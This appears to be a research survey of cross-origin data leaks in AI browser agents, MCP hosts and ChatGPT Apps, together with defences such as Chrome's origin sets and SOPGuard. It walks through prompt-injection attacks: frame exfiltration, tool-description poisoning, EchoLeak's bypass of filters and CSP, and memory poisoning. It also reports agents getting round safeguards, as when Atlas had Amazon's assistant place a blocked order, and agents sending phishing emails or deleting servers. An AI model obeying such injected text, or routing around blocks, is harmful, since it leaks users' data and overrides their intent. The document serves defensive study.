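The researchers counted a behaviour as present if it happened once, and tried at least three times before recording it as absent. A "yes" is therefore solid evidence, but a "no" could mean either that the agent had no way to do it or that its model refused. A refusal is much weaker protection than a missing capability, because different wording might overcome it.

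In Firefox, the limit clearly came from the design. The browser sent the model only the text of the outer page, in a prompt that the user could see, and only after the user clicked a button to summarise the page. Copilot could read every open tab but couldn't type into any of them. An attacker might get Copilot to mix two sites' content in an answer, but Copilot couldn't put that answer into the attacker's page.

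Every product had the logged-in user's view of web pages. Agents are therefore useful for checking an order or a calendar, but anything they read may be private.

Agents read frames so easily partly because of the form in which they receive a page. According to Iqbal, this is either text derived from the page's markup or a picture of the screen. An advert and the site's own checkout button appear side by side, and the model cannot reliably tell who supplied which. Attaching the browser's origin labels would only partly solve this. On 1,270 real web pages, Iqbal found that the browser labelled 58.7 per cent of the elements created or modified by other companies as the site's own. For example, anything the recipe page's analytics script adds is labelled as the recipe site's, even if it comes from an advertiser.

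### Stealing data through a frame

Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out one full attack, against Atlas in Agent Mode. The attacker's page contained a frame from another site, which scripts on the page could not read. The user opened the page and asked for a summary. Instructions on the page led the agent to include the frame's contents in its summary and type it into a form, which then submitted itself to the attacker's server.

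This version of the attack has two further conditions. If the attacker wants data from a bank, the bank must allow other sites to display its pages in a frame, which many sites use a header to forbid. The browser must also send the bank's cookies when it loads the frame, which it won't do if they are labelled Lax or Strict. Without those cookies, the frame shows only what a logged-out visitor would see. The researchers acknowledge that frames from other sites seldom contain secrets today.

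The attack also worked in the other direction, where neither condition applies. Suppose a webmail site shows an advert in a frame. The mailbox is the page the user has opened, so it loads with the user's cookies. The attacker only has to supply an advert containing instructions for the agent to summarise the whole page and type the summary into a form inside the advert. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also tested this direction on Atlas with their own harmless pages.

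The researchers used a simplified injection, so the test is good evidence that Atlas would carry data across the boundary once it followed the attacker's text, but weaker evidence about how often it would follow such text in ordinary use. A separate test had the same limitation. The researchers asked each agent to take any actions specified by a page, which told it to fill in two text boxes. Atlas in Agent Mode did so, but the researchers' request had largely authorized it.

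Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet refused to follow the page's instructions, but all three could read a frame from another site and type into a page, so they met the attack's other requirements. The researchers hadn't set out to develop sophisticated injections and didn't find one that worked on these three products. They conclude that, for all four agents, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

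Zenity, a security company, has since found injections that worked on all three, and presented attacks on five products at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* (2026) reports that instructions in calendar invitations, emails and social media posts led Claude's extension to send phishing emails, Comet to steal passwords from the user's 1Password account, and Gemini in Chrome to delete servers the user rented from Amazon. These attacks didn't use frames, but they include the step missing from Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests.

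Zenity also attacked Atlas, which OpenAI had already announced it was discontinuing. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reports that the researchers asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter through a link on X. Hidden text on the sign-up page led the agent to open the user's logged-in WhatsApp account and send every contact a message asking them to sign up too. WhatsApp's encryption didn't prevent this because the agent used the account as its owner would. If enough of the contacts used similar agents, the message could spread much as Kamkar's script spread through MySpace.

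In another test, Atlas put a tablet in the user's Amazon basket, but OpenAI's safety measures stopped it from completing the purchase. The researchers then had Atlas ask Amazon's shopping assistant to place the order. OpenAI's measures didn't block that request, and the assistant placed the order.

Neither news report gives success rates. SC Media ranks Chrome with Gemini as the most resistant product, while Gulf News ranks Atlas first.

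### Forged actions and false memories

An attacker may want the agent to act on another site rather than read from it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner call this cross-origin action forgery and think it is possible on the same four products if an injection succeeds.

Claude for Chrome is the most exposed of them because it's a browser extension with permission to work on every site. Unlike the other products, it could run its own JavaScript in the page and in frames from other sites. In one demonstration, instructions in a frame led it to alter the surrounding page, which the same-origin policy forbids the frame's own scripts to do. The user had to type "Yes" before it did so, so the test again didn't demonstrate a full injection. In their public summary, Roesner and Kohlbrenner caution against Claude for Chrome in particular and describe Brave, Edge and Firefox as more limited but more secure.

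Memory can carry content between sites without any injected instruction. When the researchers asked Comet which animals Alice liked, it listed seven from pages on different domains that it had read in earlier conversations. Atlas and Gemini could also combine content from past pages. If one of those pages had falsely stated that Alice liked monkeys, the agent might have added monkeys to the list.

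A false phone number would do more harm. An agent may recognise that a bank website is fake but still save its phone number as the bank's, without noting the source. Weeks later, it could give that number to a user who asks how to call the bank. The University of Washington's account of the research gives a similar example, in which a Reddit page tells the agent to post the user's bank number the next time it visits Reddit. The agent might refuse at first but follow the instruction later, when it reads it as one of its own memories. The researchers didn't run either attack, but they did find that Atlas confused which information had come from which tab, so sources can be lost in practice.

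### How often agents leak what they have just read

Most of these demonstrations show that a leak can happen but don't measure how often it does. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) presents SOPBench, a test designed to measure that rate.

In each run, the user first asks the agent to do something with private data on a source site, such as looking up an order in a shop account. The user then takes the agent to a second site, the sink, and asks for something unrelated, such as a reply to a Reddit post. The attacker has placed an instruction in the post to include the order details in the reply. Those details are still in the agent's context, even though the shop's page is no longer open.

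The researchers paired ten kinds of source, including banks, email, insurance and pharmacies, with five kinds of sink (X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms), for 50 combinations. They mostly generated imitation pages with a language model, so that no real data was at risk and the agents posted nothing on real sites.

The researchers tested five browsers, using six language models in total. Three are open source: the older research systems VisualWebArena and SeeAct, and the more recent BrowserOS. The researchers ran each of these 100 times per combination with each model. They had to operate the other two, the closed products Comet and Atlas, by hand, so they ran them only three times per combination.

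A run counted as a violation only if the agent's text exactly matched the data the attacker wanted. With attack text written by hand, violation rates for the open-source browsers ranged from 3 to 100 per cent. The lowest rate was for BrowserOS with GPT-5.4, when the agent read a personnel system and then replied on Reddit.

Three runs provide very little evidence about any one combination, but the totals are more informative. Across all 50 combinations, Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 92 of 150.

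The leak rate depended heavily on the sink. BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 leaked data to Reddit in 3 to 42 per cent of runs, depending on the source, but to Google Forms in at least 81 per cent of runs for every source. An attacker may own the whole form on Google Forms but controls only a post or comment on Reddit. Forms also exist to collect information, so a request for the user's details probably looks less out of place in a form than in a Reddit thread.

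The researchers also tried an automated attack on the open-source browsers. One language model wrote versions of the injected text, and another scored how well each version worked on the agent and explained its failures. The first model used this feedback to revise the text. For the combination with the lowest violation rate, the attack raised that rate from 3 to 49 per cent. A low rate against handwritten text therefore doesn't show that an agent is safe from an attacker who can repeatedly test and revise the text.

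BrowserOS generally leaked less than the older systems. With GPT-5.4-mini, leak rates were above 80 per cent in 32 of the 50 combinations for SeeAct and 21 for BrowserOS. BrowserOS warns its model about prompt injection in its standing instructions, which may explain part of the difference.

Exact matching misses any run where the agent leaked only part of the data or reworded it, so the true number of leaks may be higher. But the researchers wrote each injection for the data the agent had just handled, which raises the rates. Someone leaving a comment on Reddit wouldn't know whether the next reader's agent had come from a pharmacy or an airline, and would have to ask for something more general. The test also assumes that the user stays in the same conversation for both sites. The rates are for a well-informed attacker and don't measure the chance that an ordinary user loses data.

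### Leaks without an attacker

Wang and colleagues also tested BrowserOS with no hostile text. They embedded a page from one source, such as an email account, in a frame on another page, such as a GitHub issue. The user then asked the agent to summarise the whole page and write the summary in a text box on the outer page. The agent copied private data from the frame into the outer page every time, with all three models and every combination they tried.

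The agent was doing what it had been told, which makes the 100 per cent rate less alarming than it sounds. The framed email was visibly part of the page, the user had asked for a summary of everything on it, and the agent had no rule to treat the frame as belonging to someone else. A person could copy the same text by hand without breaking the same-origin policy, but they would probably notice that they were pasting their email into a public discussion. The leak also requires a private page that allows framing and loads with the user's login, so it faces the same limits as the frame attack on Atlas.

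When the agent visited the two pages in turn, with no injected text, the researchers saw no leaks. The private data was still in its context, but the agent didn't mention it while doing an unrelated task. In these tests, the agent leaked the data only when an attacker's instruction prompted it to write the data down, or when a user's request happened to cover the frame.

Data can also leak without the agent writing it anywhere. *AgentTell* (2026) examines this in 9,760 sessions with six models, using tasks where an agent's behaviour on a page may reveal a secret it already has. If a site offers several options, its operator could learn something about the user from which one the agent picks, and a test that looks for copied text would miss the leak.

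## Agent hosts that put many tools in one context

A browser agent can carry text between websites because it keeps what it reads in one context. An agent host that uses tools from several providers can carry text between them in the same way, even if it never opens a web page. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) keeps the providers' programs separate, but their tool descriptions and results still enter the same context, where the model uses all of them to choose its next action.

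### What the protocol keeps apart

The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification dates from 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a design in which a server receives only what the host sends it, so a recipe company that runs a server can't collect the user's email simply by reading the conversation.

The specification makes the host responsible for obtaining the user's consent, enforcing security policies and controlling any interaction between servers. It doesn't explain how a host should prevent one server's text from affecting the use of another server's tools. One of its design principles is that hosts should be able to combine servers "seamlessly", which would be harder if their contents were always kept separate.

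TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports that, according to its specification, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can't itself enforce its principles on consent, privacy and tool safety. The US National Security Agency (NSA) attributes much of the risk to how companies implement MCP, including weak access controls and poor approval procedures. But the NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that agents using the protocol introduce risks that established defences don't adequately address.

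Even the advice to let a person deny tool calls is only a "should" in the specification. In standards language, this means a product can depart from it if it has a reason to, unlike a binding "must".

Servers can attach hints to their tools, for example that a tool only reads data or that it contacts the outside world. If a tool has no hints, the host is meant to assume that it might delete things and bring in outside content. Hosts must distrust hints from untrusted servers. The Model Context Protocol maintainers point out that a server could label a tool as read-only and have it delete files anyway. They wrote in March that, in practice, most hosts treat the user's decision to install a server as a sign of trust and make no further distinctions.

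MCP also lacks a dependable equivalent of the origin. A web page can't choose another site's origin, so browsers can safely compare origins. The Model Context Protocol specification says a tool's name should be unique within its server, but two servers might both offer a tool called "search". It suggests adding a server identifier to the tool's name, and warns hosts not to use the name a server gives itself, because another server may have the same one. A host can create its own identifiers because it knows which connection each tool came from. But once an identifier is in the context, the model interprets it like any other text, and no rule compares identifiers the way a browser compares origins.

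### One session with two servers

Suppose a user has connected a recipe server and a mail server, and asks the agent to find a leek soup recipe and email the ingredients to Sam. The host has already asked each server for its tools and combined the answers into one list:

```
recipes.find
  "Find recipes that use a given ingredient."
  arguments: ingredient

mail.find_contact
  "Look up a person's email address."
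  arguments: name

mail.send
  "Send an email from the user's account."
  arguments: to, body
```

If nothing goes wrong, the context grows like this:

| Step | Text in the context | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing instructions | The host's developer |
| 2 | Description of the recipe tool | The recipe server's operator |
| 3 | Descriptions of the two mail tools | The mail server's operator |
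| 4 | The request about soup and Sam | The user |
| 5 | A call to "recipes.find" with "leek" | The model |
| 6 | A recipe | The recipe server's operator, or whoever wrote the recipe |
| 7 | A call to "mail.find_contact" with "Sam" | The model |
| 8 | Sam's address | The mail server's operator |
| 9 | A call to "mail.send" with the address and ingredients | The model |

The recipe server receives only the word "leek". The mail server receives a list of ingredients along with Sam's name and address. Neither server has access to what the other returned, so the separation in the specification has worked.

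By step 9, however, the model has read two pieces of text from the recipe server, and either could have contained a sentence about where to send emails. The host can check that the "to" argument is text, as the mail server's schema requires, but an attacker's address passes that check just as Sam's does. The tool description is particularly useful to an attacker because it is in the context before the user asks for anything. It can affect requests that have nothing to do with recipes, even if the model never calls the recipe tool.

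Data can also travel the other way. If the user later asks for another recipe, the model could put Sam's address in the "ingredient" argument, and the host would send it to the recipe company.

The July 2026 revision removed sessions from the protocol, and each request now carries everything the server needs to interpret it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This had little effect on the separation between providers, because each session had covered the connection to a single server. Security depends on the whole conversation, and only the host has a record of which servers have contributed to it.

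### Message roles

The roles that hosts attach to text give the model some information about the text's source. OpenAI's five roles, from most to least trusted, are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. System messages contain standing instructions from the model's vendor, and developer messages contain those from the application's developer. User messages contain the person's requests, assistant messages the model's earlier output, and tool messages the tool results. Anthropic and Google use four roles in a similar order.

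Vendors train their models to follow the higher-ranked message when two messages conflict. If a leek recipe fetched by a tool contained an instruction to ignore the user and email the page to all the user's contacts, a well-trained model should refuse, because the user outranks a tool. This training makes attacks harder. But a browser's origin check gives the same result however a script is written, whereas training only changes how likely the model is to follow an instruction, so an attacker can keep trying different wording.

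The ranking also doesn't separate providers from each other, because results from the recipe server and the mail server both arrive as tool messages with the same rank. A boundary between providers would depend on which provider the text came from, and the role identifies only the kind of text.

An attacker also doesn't always need to contradict the user. The request for soup mentioned Sam but gave no address. If the recipe server's text supplied one, the model could use it and still appear to be doing what the user asked.

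Some hosts also put outside text in the highest-ranked role. Li and colleagues found that seven of their twelve hosts loaded the names and descriptions of skills in that role. A skill is a file of instructions for a particular kind of task, and users often install skills written by strangers. Claude Code put recent commit messages in the same role, although anyone who proposes a change to a project can write one.

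Text can also move up the ranking. If a low-ranked tool result leads an agent to write something to a memory file, the host may later load that file with a higher rank. The researchers reported these problems to the developers of all twelve hosts, and some, including those of Codex and Gemini CLI, have released new versions to reduce the risk.

Many hosts use labels to show the model where each piece of text begins and ends. These labels are ordinary text, so a tool provider can imitate them in its tool's description and make the next sentence appear to come from the host. A website can prevent the equivalent attack in HTML by escaping the "<" character. An agent host could likewise remove imitation labels, but the model might still treat a phrase such as "end of tool description" as a boundary.

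### Descriptions that change how other tools work

In April 2025, the Swiss security company Invariant Labs demonstrated tool poisoning, its name for attacks that hide instructions in tool descriptions. Its first example was a tool for adding two numbers. The description contained instructions to read a private key from the user's computer and include it as an extra argument. When a user of Cursor, a code editor with an agent, asked for a sum, the agent sent the key and the numbers to the malicious server that provided the tool.

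The company then tried two servers together. One was trustworthy and offered a tool for sending email. The other was malicious, and the description of its tool contained a false claim that all emails had to go to a particular address. The agent sent the user's emails to that address, even when the user had named someone else. The malicious server never contacted the trustworthy one, and the email tool's code worked correctly.

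This is similar to a problem Netscape had in the 1990s, when an unsigned script could redefine functions that a signed script on the same page relied on. A tool description can have much the same effect by changing the arguments the model passes to another tool, even though it can't rewrite that tool's code.

A server can also present harmless tool descriptions until the user approves it, then change them. The specification lets a server change its list of tools and provides a message for notifying hosts. Invariant Labs recommended that hosts store a hash of each description and check it again later, much as subresource integrity lets a browser check a third-party script. This would detect a changed description but not one that was malicious from the start.

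In May 2025, the company published an attack that needed only one server, which was not malicious. GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, offers an MCP server that can read a user's public and private projects. Anyone can post an issue, usually a bug report, on a public project. The researchers posted one containing instructions for agents. When the user asked Claude Desktop to look at the project's open issues, the agent read the issue, retrieved information from the user's private projects and published it in a proposed change to the public one. The leaked details included the user's salary and plans to move abroad, all invented for the demonstration.

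Keeping GitHub's server apart from other servers would not have prevented this, because the server returned a stranger's text and the user's private data over the same connection, just as one website can contain pages by many people. Invariant Labs suggested limiting an agent to one project per session. This would protect the private projects but prevent the agent from doing work that involves several projects.

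Other attacks depend on a combination of tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers describe one in which researchers put instructions in the description of a Google Calendar event. The agent read the event through a calendar server and then used a separate tool that could run programs on the user's computer. The maintainers consider the second tool crucial because any agent that can run commands without restriction is "one injected instruction away from exfiltration". They add that MCP makes such combinations easy to assemble.

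These demonstrations show that the attacks were possible with the models of 2025, but not how often they would have worked. The demonstrations involved different models and products, and the researchers chose the wording of each attack. Better training has probably made some of the attacks harder, but the text of all the tools still goes into the same context.

### ChatGPT Apps

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Apps in October 2025 and opened a public store for them that December. Each app has an MCP server run by its developer, and many also have a widget, an interactive panel in the conversation. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) reports 122 apps in December 2025 and 888 on 4 May 2026. Developers added 369 in March alone. Once a user connects an app, the model can call it in any conversation, even if the user doesn't mention it.

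Widgets are web pages, so they get some of the web's protection. ChatGPT displays each one inside a frame with a different origin from chatgpt.com, and the same-origin policy stops the widget's scripts from reading the chat page. That frame contains a second frame with the developer's code. The two frames share an origin, so the same-origin policy doesn't separate them, and OpenAI relies on a browser setting that restricts what the inner frame can do. Through ChatGPT, a widget can call its own app's tools but not another app's.

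The chat context has no such divisions. This is deliberate, so that a user can find a flight with one app and add it to their calendar with another, or compare prices from a hotel app and a rewards app. OpenAI also documents a function that lets a widget post a message to the model. A recipe app, for example, uses it to ask which ingredients the user could substitute. Wang, Jha and Lin found the function in 75 of the 888 apps.

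To test whether one app could misuse this function to affect another, the researchers built an attractions finder and a hotel-booking app with a single search tool. In their first attack, a user asks the finder for viewpoints near Tokyo. The finder returns a genuine list, but its widget also posts a message claiming that the user is really going to Osaka and that hotel searches should use that city. When the user later asks for hotels, the model calls the booking app with "Osaka". The booking app receives a valid request and can't tell that another app influenced it.

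In the second attack, the finder's message tells the model to call the booking app without waiting for the user to ask for a hotel. The finder has no permission to call the app itself, so it gets the model to make the call, which makes the model a confused deputy.

A user who wanted a hotel in Tokyo would have a fair chance of noticing a list of hotels in Osaka, but would be much more likely to miss a slightly altered date or price limit. Even a user who noticed the mistake would probably blame the hotel app or the model, since the attractions finder had returned correct results for its own query.

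Both attacks worked on all six models available in ChatGPT in May 2026, from o3 to GPT-5.5 Thinking. The researchers had to reword the message for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which received it in the user role and so treated it as if the user had typed it. They ran several sessions for each model but did not report how often the attacks succeeded.

Wang, Jha and Lin also found that GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions placed in a tool's description. When they placed instructions in the structured part of a tool's results, the model received them but didn't act on any version they tried. Training therefore seems to have helped the model resist instructions in results. Descriptions are harder to treat as untrusted, because the model relies on them to use the tool.

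The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI on 9 March 2026. OpenAI classed the report as outside its bounty programme, which treats prompt injection as model behaviour rather than a platform flaw. In May, every app could still use the documented function and some undocumented settings that could raise a message's priority or hide it from the user.

The tested apps were never in the public store, so the study doesn't show whether OpenAI's reviewers would have rejected the malicious one. Review would be difficult because some apps build their messages from text that their servers supply at run time, and a developer can change that text after approval. The researchers could examine only the code that ran in the browser, so OpenAI may also have protections on its servers.

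OpenAI could remove the function, but that would break apps that use it properly, and tool descriptions would still influence the model. Wang, Jha and Lin prefer giving each app its own context, with a controlled way to return results to the main conversation.

### Leaks through the chat page

To prevent leaks, a host has to control where data can go as well as which text the model reads. The Model Context Protocol maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing (limiting what a program can access) to guarantee that a tool can't send data out. These measures can stop a recipe tool from contacting an unknown server, but they can't stop the model from including private data in a recipe search, because the host has to let that search reach the recipe server.

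Data can also leak through the address of an image in the model's answer, because the browser requests the image from that address as soon as it displays the answer. Chat applications usually let models add images with Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text.

EchoLeak, a vulnerability that Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, used such an image to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers questions about a person's work by searching their email and documents. The attack began with an ordinary email from outside the recipient's company. When the recipient later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. Instructions in the email then led the model to write an image address containing private data from the context. The recipient didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

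Microsoft had several defences against this. One filter looked for injected instructions, but the attackers got past it by wording their email as if to a person and not mentioning AI. Another removed links to outside sites but missed one of Markdown's ways of writing links and images.

The chat page's content security policy (CSP) was the last defence. It allowed images only from a list of approved hosts, so the browser would have refused to contact the attacker's server directly. But the list included a Microsoft Teams host with a service that fetched other web addresses. The researchers put the attacker's address, with the stolen data, inside a request to that service. The browser sent the request because the host was approved, and the Teams service then contacted the attacker's server.

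Approved hosts had undermined many websites' policies in a similar way. Removing the Teams host from the list would have closed this route, but another approved host might have had a similar service.

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak vulnerability on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected. The attack needed only an assistant that put a stranger's email in the same context as confidential documents, and a page that would request a URL written by the model. It didn't require malicious tools, or even more than one provider.

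### Tools offered by web pages

WebMCP, a proposal developed by engineers at Google and Microsoft, lets a web page offer tools to a browser agent. The page can either register JavaScript functions or add descriptions to its HTML forms. For example, shop.example could offer a tool called "add_to_basket", so that the agent wouldn't have to find and click the right button. According to Google's guidance for developers, this is faster and more reliable than having an agent work out how to operate the page. Google began an early preview in Chrome in February 2026.

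When the agent calls the tool, the tool's code runs in the shop's page with the shop's origin and the user's existing login. The same-origin policy still prevents that code from reading the user's mailbox. The browser can also identify which origin registered the tool, which is a better basis for a boundary than an MCP server's self-declared name.

The shop's descriptions and results still go into the agent's context, where they can influence what it does on other sites. The proposal's security notes list malicious descriptions, malicious results, and requests for more arguments than a site needs among the risks. A clothing shop's search tool might ask for the user's age and location, and an agent trying to be helpful could supply both from what it had learned elsewhere. The agent would then disclose private data without any hidden instruction, because the tool's ordinary definition would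 include the request.

WebMCP could reduce some mistakes that agents make when they read a page as text or as a picture, such as confusing an advert with the site's own button. A site could still deliberately mislead an agent through a tool's description, so the agent would have to decide how far to believe that description.

### Agents compared with operating systems

Operating systems solved a similar problem decades ago, when programs belonging to different people first had to share a computer. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) looks for equivalent protections in four open-source agents that run on the user's own machine or server. OpenClaw, the best known, can install skills written by other people and use its owner's files, email and other accounts. IronClaw is a version designed for security, Nanobot is a much smaller program, and NemoClaw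 runs OpenClaw inside a restricted environment.

An operating system lets one program receive another's output without letting it read the rest of that program's memory. The researchers found no deliberate policy in any of the four agents for isolating tools' contexts in a similar way. Some separation occurred by accident, when an agent summarised a long conversation to save space and left out earlier results. This protection is unreliable because the summary may keep an attacker's instruction but omit where it came from.

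Pirch and colleagues also tried 16 attacks on the agents, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. All 16 worked on OpenClaw, 11 on NemoClaw, and seven each on IronClaw and Nanobot, although some attacks didn't apply to the last two. Two of the attacks worked on all four agents. In one, a person who was allowed to message the agent could get data from another person's conversation with it. In the other, the attacker got the agent to message outsiders without authorization.

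Most of these attacks tested access to files, accounts and other users' conversations, so the success rates are only indirect evidence about the shared context. The researchers found that tools have no separate contexts by examining how the agents work. They excluded coding agents such as Claude Code, which they consider more tightly controlled, and used the tested agents' recommended settings wherever possible. They ran the main tests with an open model from the Qwen family. When they repeated the tests on IronClaw with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5, most attacks still worked, though some needed new wording.

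Some of the agents did restrict what a tool's program could do. IronClaw ran many tools in a sandbox that let them open files only in the agent's workspace and contact only approved addresses. NemoClaw put the whole agent in a sandbox and filtered its network connections. Either sandbox could stop a recipe tool from opening the user's private files by itself. But the recipe it returned would still go into the context, next to the results of tools that had permission to read those files.

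## Origin rules for browser agents

A browser tracks the origin of every page it loads, and three designs use this information to limit what a browser agent can do. Trail of Bits would stop an agent from sending requests once its context contains text from two origins. Google's design for Chrome limits which origins an agent may use for each task. SOPGuard, a research system, labels what the agent reads and asks the user before text from one origin goes into a page on another. Trail of Bits' rule would block the recipe and shopping task, while the other two would allow it. None of the three distinguishes a shop's own text from the reviews strangers write on its pages.

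### Counting the origins in the context

Under the rule that Trail of Bits proposes, the host keeps a list of origins for each chat. Every page or attachment that a tool loads adds its origin to the list, and each file counts as a separate origin. The length of the list determines where the agent may send requests:

| Origins in the context | Requests allowed |
|---|---|
| None | To any site |
| One | Only to that origin |
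| Two or more | None |

The rule in the last row exists because once the model has read text from several origins, nobody can tell which of them influenced its output. Navigator 3's accumulator similarly collected a taint code from everything a script had tested. But Netscape asked the user what to do when the codes conflicted, whereas this rule blocks the request.

The shopping task fails at its second step. The chat starts with no origins, so the agent can open the soup recipe at https://recipes.example. After that, it can contact only recipes.example and can't open the shop. If it opened the shop first, it couldn't open the recipe. The user could copy the ingredients into a new chat by hand, but that is much of the work they wanted the agent to do.

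The rule also blocks the email theft, because mail.example is a different origin. It doesn't stop every leak, since the user's own messages don't count as an origin. If the user had typed their home address into the chat, hidden text on the recipe page could still make the agent append it to a recipes.example URL.

Web search needs special treatment because a results page contains text from many sites, and the search itself can leak data. Trail of Bits recommends treating search as a tool with multiple origins and allowing it only when the context contains no origins. Under this rule, an agent that searched for a soup recipe could not open any of the results.

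Trail of Bits describes its rule as a long-term idea that needs more research. For the short term, it suggests running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's cookies. That agent could read the recipe, but it couldn't use the shop account unless the user logged in again in that browser.

### Agent Origin Sets in Chrome

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) gives the example of an agent that collects ingredients on one site and fills a shopping cart on another. Chrome's Agent Origin Sets limit such an agent to the origins its task requires.

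The planner, the model that reads web pages and proposes actions, also proposes the origins it wants to use. A gating function decides whether each one is relevant to the user's task and puts the approved ones in two sets. For the groceries, a sensible result would be:

| Origin | Set | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| recipes.example | Read-only | Read pages |
| shop.example | Read-writable | Read, click and type |
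| ads.example, in a frame | Neither | Nothing, because the browser leaves out the frame |
| mail.example | Neither | Nothing |

The gating function isn't exposed to untrusted web content. When the planner tries to open a new origin, Chrome checks the request with a variant of its User Alignment Critic, a separate Gemini model that compares a proposed action with the user's goal using only metadata about the action. If hidden text on the recipe page caused the planner to try to open the mailbox, the critic would receive a request for mail.example during a grocery task, without that text, and should refuse it.

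Parker also describes a check that allows addresses written by the model only if they are known and public. This is meant to stop the agent from opening an address at recipes.example with private text appended. The check follows a fixed rule, so an attacker can't use persuasive text to get around it.

The recipe could still lead the agent to order ten times as much saffron at the shop. The origin sets would not block this, because the agent is meant to carry a list from one site to the other. Preventing it depends on the user and on the critic, which also vets individual actions. Parker says Chrome's agent will "try to pause" before a purchase, a message or another consequential step.

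Origin sets give less protection if the user also wants the ingredients emailed to Sam. The agent then needs to read and write at mail.example, and it could send a message to Sam or to an attacker from that same approved origin.

### What Google has shipped

The first version Google built tracked only the read-writable set, and Parker doesn't explain how it handled reading. If the agent could read only the origins in that set, the recipe site had to be writable too, and hidden text could get the agent to post a comment there. If the agent could read any origin, it could still see the advert in the frame.

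Google launched auto browse, the Chrome feature that operates websites for the user, on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). Around that time, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Chrome with Gemini could read a frame from another site. This suggests that the browser wasn't yet hiding such frames, though a gating function might instead have judged their test frame relevant.

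Later announcements don't settle the matter. In April, Bawa (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* that the team was adjusting its agent defences in response to real use. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), a Google post from August, lists the restriction to relevant origins among Chrome's main protections for agents but doesn't distinguish reading from writing.

Chromium's source code includes settings for confirming an agent's move to a new origin, including a trial mode that requests a decision from a server but only logs the answer. Another setting, on by default, gives the agent's own navigations an opaque origin, meaning one that matches no site. This should make the browser leave out cookies labelled SameSite=Strict. Engineers have built these controls, but it is unclear from the settings which of them ordinary users have, or whether the read-only set has shipped.

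Even the full design relies on the browser to attribute content to its source. Iqbal points out that the browser treats text that an advertiser's script adds to the recipe page as the site's own, so the text passes Chrome's check.

### How SOPGuard follows text through a model

Wang and colleagues used SOPBench to measure how often browser agents leak data. They also built a defence called SOPGuard, a modification to the open-source browser BrowserOS. SOPGuard lets the agent read any site and intervenes when the agent is about to type something into a page.

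Whenever the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text in a database with the page's origin as its label. Each entry also lists any earlier entries it was derived from. During the shopping task, the database might contain this:

| Entry | Content | Label | Derived from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The soup recipe | recipes.example | Nothing earlier |
| 2 | A list of eight ingredients | recipes.example | Entry 1 |
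| 3 | The shop's home page | shop.example | Nothing earlier |

The second entry is the difficult one, because the model wrote the list itself. Navigator 3 could follow a value through a script because the browser carried out every step of the script. SOPGuard can't follow text through a language model in this way, so it asks the model. After each response, it gives the agent's own model the user's request, the database and the response. The model identifies any new pieces of data and the entries each one came from. A new piece $r$ then receives all the labels of those entries:

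$$O_r = \bigcup_{j \in J_r} O_j$$

Here $O_r$ is the new piece's set of labels, $J_r$ is the set of entries the model named, and $O_j$ is the set of labels on entry $j$. If the agent calculated the cost of the soup from the recipe's quantities and the shop's prices, the total would have both sites' labels.

Before the agent types text $x$ into a page $w$, SOPGuard looks for the text in its database. If it finds no match, it asks the model where the text came from. It interrupts the agent if any of the labels differs from the page's origin, $o(w)$:

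$$\exists\, o \in O_x : o \neq o(w)$$

A pop-up then lists the origins and has two buttons, Approve and Deny. The cost of the soup would trigger a pop-up at either site, because one of its labels would always differ from that site's origin.

A simpler system could apply the labels of every page the agent has read to everything it writes, without using a model. Wang and colleagues rejected this because an agent that had visited one site would trigger a warning whenever it wrote on another, even if the text was unrelated to the first site.

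Both methods were tested on data from two to ten origins and scored with the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of labels in both the correct and predicted sets divided by the number in either. If the correct labels are recipes.example and shop.example but the system gives only the first, the score is 0.5. SOPGuard averaged at least 0.955 with GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3. With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, it stayed above 0.9 for two to eight origins. The simpler method scored consistently low.

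With SOPGuard, the agent can read the recipe and open the shop without interruption. When it types "leeks" into the shop's search box, the user gets a pop-up about text moving from recipes.example to shop.example. If the agent searches for each ingredient separately, the user could get eight of these pop-ups. If hidden text then leads the agent to type an email into the recipe site's comment form, a ninth pop-up would list mail.example and recipes.example. The user might notice the difference, or might click Approve again out of habit. Netscape had left tainting off partly because of such dialogs.

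### What SOPGuard's zero depends on

SOPGuard reduced the violation rate on SOPBench to 0.00, both in the tests with an attacker and in those without one.

SOPGuard had little effect on the agent's ordinary work. Wang and colleagues tested BrowserOS with and without it on three existing benchmarks and on 100 harmless tasks of their own involving several origins, using three models and running each test five times. The average scores differed by at most 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The agents completed all 100 of the researchers' own tasks but much smaller shares of the existing benchmarks.

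Tasks took between 2.07 and 5.79 per cent longer with SOPGuard. On the researchers' own tasks, that meant about two to three extra seconds. A person would have little time to read and answer a pop-up in that time, so the increase probably reflects the software's own delay. The extra calls to the model also cost money.

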